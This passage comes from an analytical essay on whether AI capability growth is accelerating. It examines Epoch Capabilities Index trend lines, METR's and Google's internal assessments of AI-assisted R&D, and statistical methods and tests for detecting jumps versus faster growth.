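| Reasoning, without o1-mini | 13.9 | 137.7 |

When GPT-4 is excluded, non-reasoning models improve by almost 11 points a year, and reasoning models improve only 1.3 times as fast, rather than 2.2 times. The jump of about 5 points hardly changes. These data therefore give much stronger evidence for a jump in September 2024 than for a doubling of the growth rate then.

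GPT-4 matters because the next record came almost a year later and was only 0.3 points higher. If GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of the trend, the slow growth after it was partly a return to normal. If it was on the trend, progress really was slow in 2023 and sped up in early 2024, before reasoning models were released. Data from before GPT-4 could help decide between these explanations, but they are poor. In the earlier table from Epoch AI, GPT-3.5 scores 118.6, which implies average growth of 4 points a year from March 2022 to the release of Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, so the average could plausibly have been between 2 and 11 points a year.

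The factor model would have the same few scores from 2022 and 2023, so it could not settle the question either. But it would show the problem more clearly by giving a wide uncertainty band for the 2023 growth rate instead of a single line.

The acceleration may also have been temporary. The essay *METR Time Horizons* describes the 80% time horizon, the length of tasks that AI models complete four times out of five, as nearly flat after GPT-4. It then rose quickly as developers expanded reinforcement learning (training that rewards an AI model for successful attempts), and returned to its earlier slope after o3. The ECI does not show this return. Its records rose by 14.6 points a year from o3 in April 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, slightly faster than the line for all reasoning models.

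### A record above the trend

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 with an ECI of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to data from before Astra, predicted 167.9 for that day, with a 90% interval of about 164.3 to 173.9. The new record was 6 points above the forecast and right at the top of the interval. Epoch AI mentions the debate about AI speeding up AI research but notes that this score is "just one data point".

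At least three explanations fit that point. The trend may be unchanged, with Claude Fable 5.2 temporarily ahead of it or its score partly due to luck. Capability may have jumped by 6 points and then continued growing at the old pace. Or the growth rate may have doubled in June 2026, when the data for the fitted line ended. The next table shows the trend under each explanation.

| Explanation | November 2026 | February 2027 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
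|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary lead or luck | 168 | 171 | 175 | 182 |
| Lasting jump | 174 | 178 | 181 | 188 |
| Doubled growth since June 2026 | 174 | 181 | 188 | 202 |

A jump and a doubling of growth predict the same value for November 2026, so a more precise score for Claude Fable 5.2 would not distinguish them. Three months later, the predictions differ by less than 4 points. One or two releases would not be enough to detect that difference, because the 90% interval for a single frontier model is about ±3 points and AI models also scatter around the trend. Six months after November, the difference is 7 points, which should be detectable with several releases.

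GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 was also above the line, which was at about 166 in September, but well inside the interval. Two high scores in a row are somewhat stronger evidence than one. They still do not distinguish a jump from faster growth, especially if the same new training methods or larger budgets helped both developers.

### Evidence from inside the laboratories

AI developers have data that outsiders lack, including results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on such data. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal figures on benchmarks, computing power and staff.

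METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including AI models from all developers gave 1.4.

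METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The earlier values for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. The public ECI values suggest a third explanation. The table compares Anthropic's best model with the best from any developer on three dates.

| | 29 February 2024 | 29 September 2025 | 9 November 2026 | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Ratio |
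|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best from Anthropic | 126.5 | 146.9 | 174 | 12.9 | 24.4 | 1.9 |
| Best from any developer | 126.5 | 150.0 | 174 | 14.8 | 21.6 | 1.5 |

The ratios are close to METR's, although this calculation uses only the values on three dates and ends on the day a record was set. Anthropic held the record at the start and end but was 3 points behind in between, so its growth includes catching up, unlike the frontier's growth. The lower ratio is therefore the better measure of how fast AI as a whole is improving.

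The capability frontier can become steeper without any developer speeding up, if a fast-improving developer overtakes a slower one. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes the same effect for revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so growth in their combined revenue rose as Anthropic's share increased. A factor model with a lasting gap for each developer could in principle distinguish this effect from developers speeding up.

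METR was more tentative about the cause, attributing perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's contribution to research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had played a larger part in late 2025. Benchmark scores show how fast capability rises, but they cannot by themselves divide the acceleration among its causes.

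Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the AI models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This suggests that people with access to the same private data can disagree about when progress has sped up.

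By contrast, Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google DeepMind's own work, although AI had automated some parts of the research. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November, however, Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

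The findings from the two companies are compatible, because one developer can accelerate while another does not. Interpretations of above-trend results also differ. Google DeepMind attributed one to unusually large inputs, which suggests a jump that need not repeat, while METR saw a faster pace in a longer series of results. A factor model's common trend would combine both developers, so it could show a moderate acceleration that describes neither well.

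### One step or two

In all of these estimates, the analyst first estimates a capability value for each AI model and then fits a line or curve to the values. How much of the uncertainty in those values is lost depends on how the analyst fits the line or curve.

The estimated values are uncertain, some more than others, but in the simplest version the analyst treats them as exact and equally reliable. In the table from Epoch AI, the 90% interval for GPT-4 is 9.3 points wide, compared with 2.8 for o1. GPT-4 also has a large influence on the non-reasoning trend because it is at the start of the line. For each point that its value is too high, the estimated growth rate is 0.44 points a year too low. If GPT-4's true value were at the bottom of its interval, the non-reasoning trend would rise by 8.8 points a year instead of 6.4.

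Errors that several AI models share are harder to notice. Suppose the first step overestimates the difficulty of the benchmarks introduced in 2025, so that all later AI models appear 2 points too capable. The later values still lie close to a line, so the usual standard error of the slope remains small, but the slope is too steep by about 1 point a year if the line covers two years. Separate intervals for each AI model do not show whether the models share errors, so the analyst also needs to know how the errors are correlated.

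Two-step estimates can still account for measurement error. Epoch deals with much of this problem by recalculating the index from 500 resampled datasets and fitting the trend to each. Its intervals for the growth rates and forecasts therefore include uncertainty from the first step as well as the scatter of AI models around the line.

The remaining assumption is that the trend itself is a straight line. Epoch's 90% forecast interval widens from 8 points in June 2026, when the data for the line end, to 10 points on 1 January 2027. If the trend also had monthly shocks with a standard deviation of 1 point, the interval for January would be about 13 points wide, and it would keep widening faster than Epoch's. With such shocks, Claude Fable 5.2's score would also have been less surprising.

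Joint estimation includes such shocks and lets the trend and the capability estimates affect each other. Suppose the trend predicts a capability of 168 for Claude Fable 5.2, with a standard deviation of 3, while its benchmark scores imply 174, with a standard deviation of 2. The joint estimate is 172. This is an improvement if the high score was partly luck, but if capability really jumped, the estimate understates the jump and would confuse a reader who expects the index to reflect only test results. An incorrect assumption about the trend can therefore distort the estimate for every AI model, whereas in the two-step method it affects only the trend line.

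Joint estimation is practical even with irregular data. García-Albán and Jarrín (2025), in *Tracking the economy at high frequency*, built a Bayesian factor model that combines weekly, monthly and quarterly official statistics into a single index. They designed it for places with severely limited data, and it allows shock sizes to change over time. Economic indicators do not saturate as benchmarks do, so the model's success does not show that the method would work for benchmarks.

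A compromise is to apply a Kalman smoother to the ECI's capability values, using the full matrix of their correlated errors. An analyst could calculate this matrix from the Bayesian version of the ECI, introduced by Barry, which produces many plausible sets of capability values for all AI models together. Because the ECI makes only weak assumptions about capability, the result should be close to that of joint estimation, with far less computation. It would inherit any faults of the ECI estimates, including the sensitivity to clipped perfect scores that Tim H pointed out. But this approach is a sensible first version to build because it would keep the index itself free of assumptions about progress over time.

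### A test for the factor model

A convincing test would compare at least three methods on the same data: a straight line through the ECI values, a line with a bend or jump, and the joint factor model. It would start with simulated panels that have the same 59 benchmarks, 44 months and empty cells as the real one. The next table lists suitable capability histories to simulate, all starting with growth of 14 points a year.

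| Simulated history | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Steady growth | No change |
| Jump of 5 points in one month | Higher level, same growth |
| Growth doubles to 28 points a year | Same level at first, faster growth |
| One AI model is 5 points ahead, later ones are not | No lasting change |
| Training adds 4 points to three quarters of the benchmarks | No general change |

All methods will probably fail on the last history, but the size of their errors would still be useful to know. Half of the panels should use a different link function from the fitted models, because a method that works only when its assumptions are true is of little use.

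To compare fairly how often and how soon the methods detect changes in the other panels, the researcher should first adjust each method so that it reports a change in 5% of the panels with steady growth. With 1,000 panels per history, chance would typically move this false-alarm rate by only 0.7 percentage points. The researcher should also record how often each method mistakes a jump for faster growth, because the two imply very different forecasts.

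The second part of the test uses real data. At the end of each month from January 2025, the researcher fits every method to the scores published by then and forecasts the scores of AI models released in the following three, six and twelve months. This requires test dates as well as release dates, and the researcher has to recalculate the ECI each month instead of using today's values. The researcher should forecast scores on individual benchmarks, because each method has its own capability scale and an acceleration on one scale can be absent from another.

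This part has limited power. The period from January 2025 to August 2026 contains only three non-overlapping six-month periods, so one unusual half-year could determine the winner. It is therefore important to choose the settings, such as the variance of the trend shocks, before looking at the results.

Researchers can also test the trend by removing a benchmark's later scores and predicting them from the other benchmarks. They have to keep the early scores because the model cannot estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope without them. If a trend estimated without the later mathematics scores still predicts them well, it probably captures something general. WeirdML would be an especially informative test because it showed no acceleration when the other measures did.

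Finally, the test should measure how much new data change the trend estimate. The estimate is of little use for monitoring if these revisions are as large as the acceleration it is supposed to detect. The two tables from Epoch AI suggest how large revisions might be. For 14 record-setting AI models that appear in both, leaving out the two anchors, the values changed by half a point on average. Values for recent models can change more. In the earlier table, Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2, which came out three weeks later, but in the later table GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead.

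The researcher should save each month's estimates of the level and the growth rate, then compare them with estimates for the same month made three and twelve months later. About 90% of the later estimates should lie within the original 90% intervals, or slightly more, because the later estimates also contain error. If far fewer do, the intervals are too narrow, and an analyst should not announce an acceleration until it is clearly larger than the usual revision.
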